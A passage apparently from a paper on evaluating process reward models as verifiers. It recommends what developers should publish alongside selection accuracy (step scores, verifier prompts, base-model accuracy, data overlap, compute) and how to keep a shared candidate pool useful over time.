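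A paper that uses the harness should publish every step score, not just the final accuracy. At ten steps per solution, that is about 320,000 scores per generator. Readers could then apply a different scoring rule, plot accuracy for every N up to 64, or compare two verifiers question by question, without running any model again. If the verifier writes checks, the paper should also publish their text, which shows how many ended without a verdict.

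The scores need some context from the developers:

- the verifier's exact prompt, software versions and sampling settings, with results from several runs if its checks are random
- the base model's accuracy when it answers the questions itself
- any overlap between the training data and the test questions
- the computation used per candidate, including the tokens written

Papers rarely report the base model's accuracy, but it would be especially useful as verifiers get stronger. Developers could also run the answer-matching test on the stored pool by having the base model solve each question once and choosing a candidate whose answer matches. A PRM that selects no better than this may still check steps well, but its selection accuracy wouldn't be evidence that it does.

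A public pool also becomes less useful over time. Developers can tune their verifiers on it, even unintentionally, and generators improve until most candidates are right. Keeping some questions private would limit the tuning, and adding candidates from new generators each year would keep the test hard enough to separate good verifiers. The old pools should stay available unchanged, because replacing them would prevent comparison with earlier papers.
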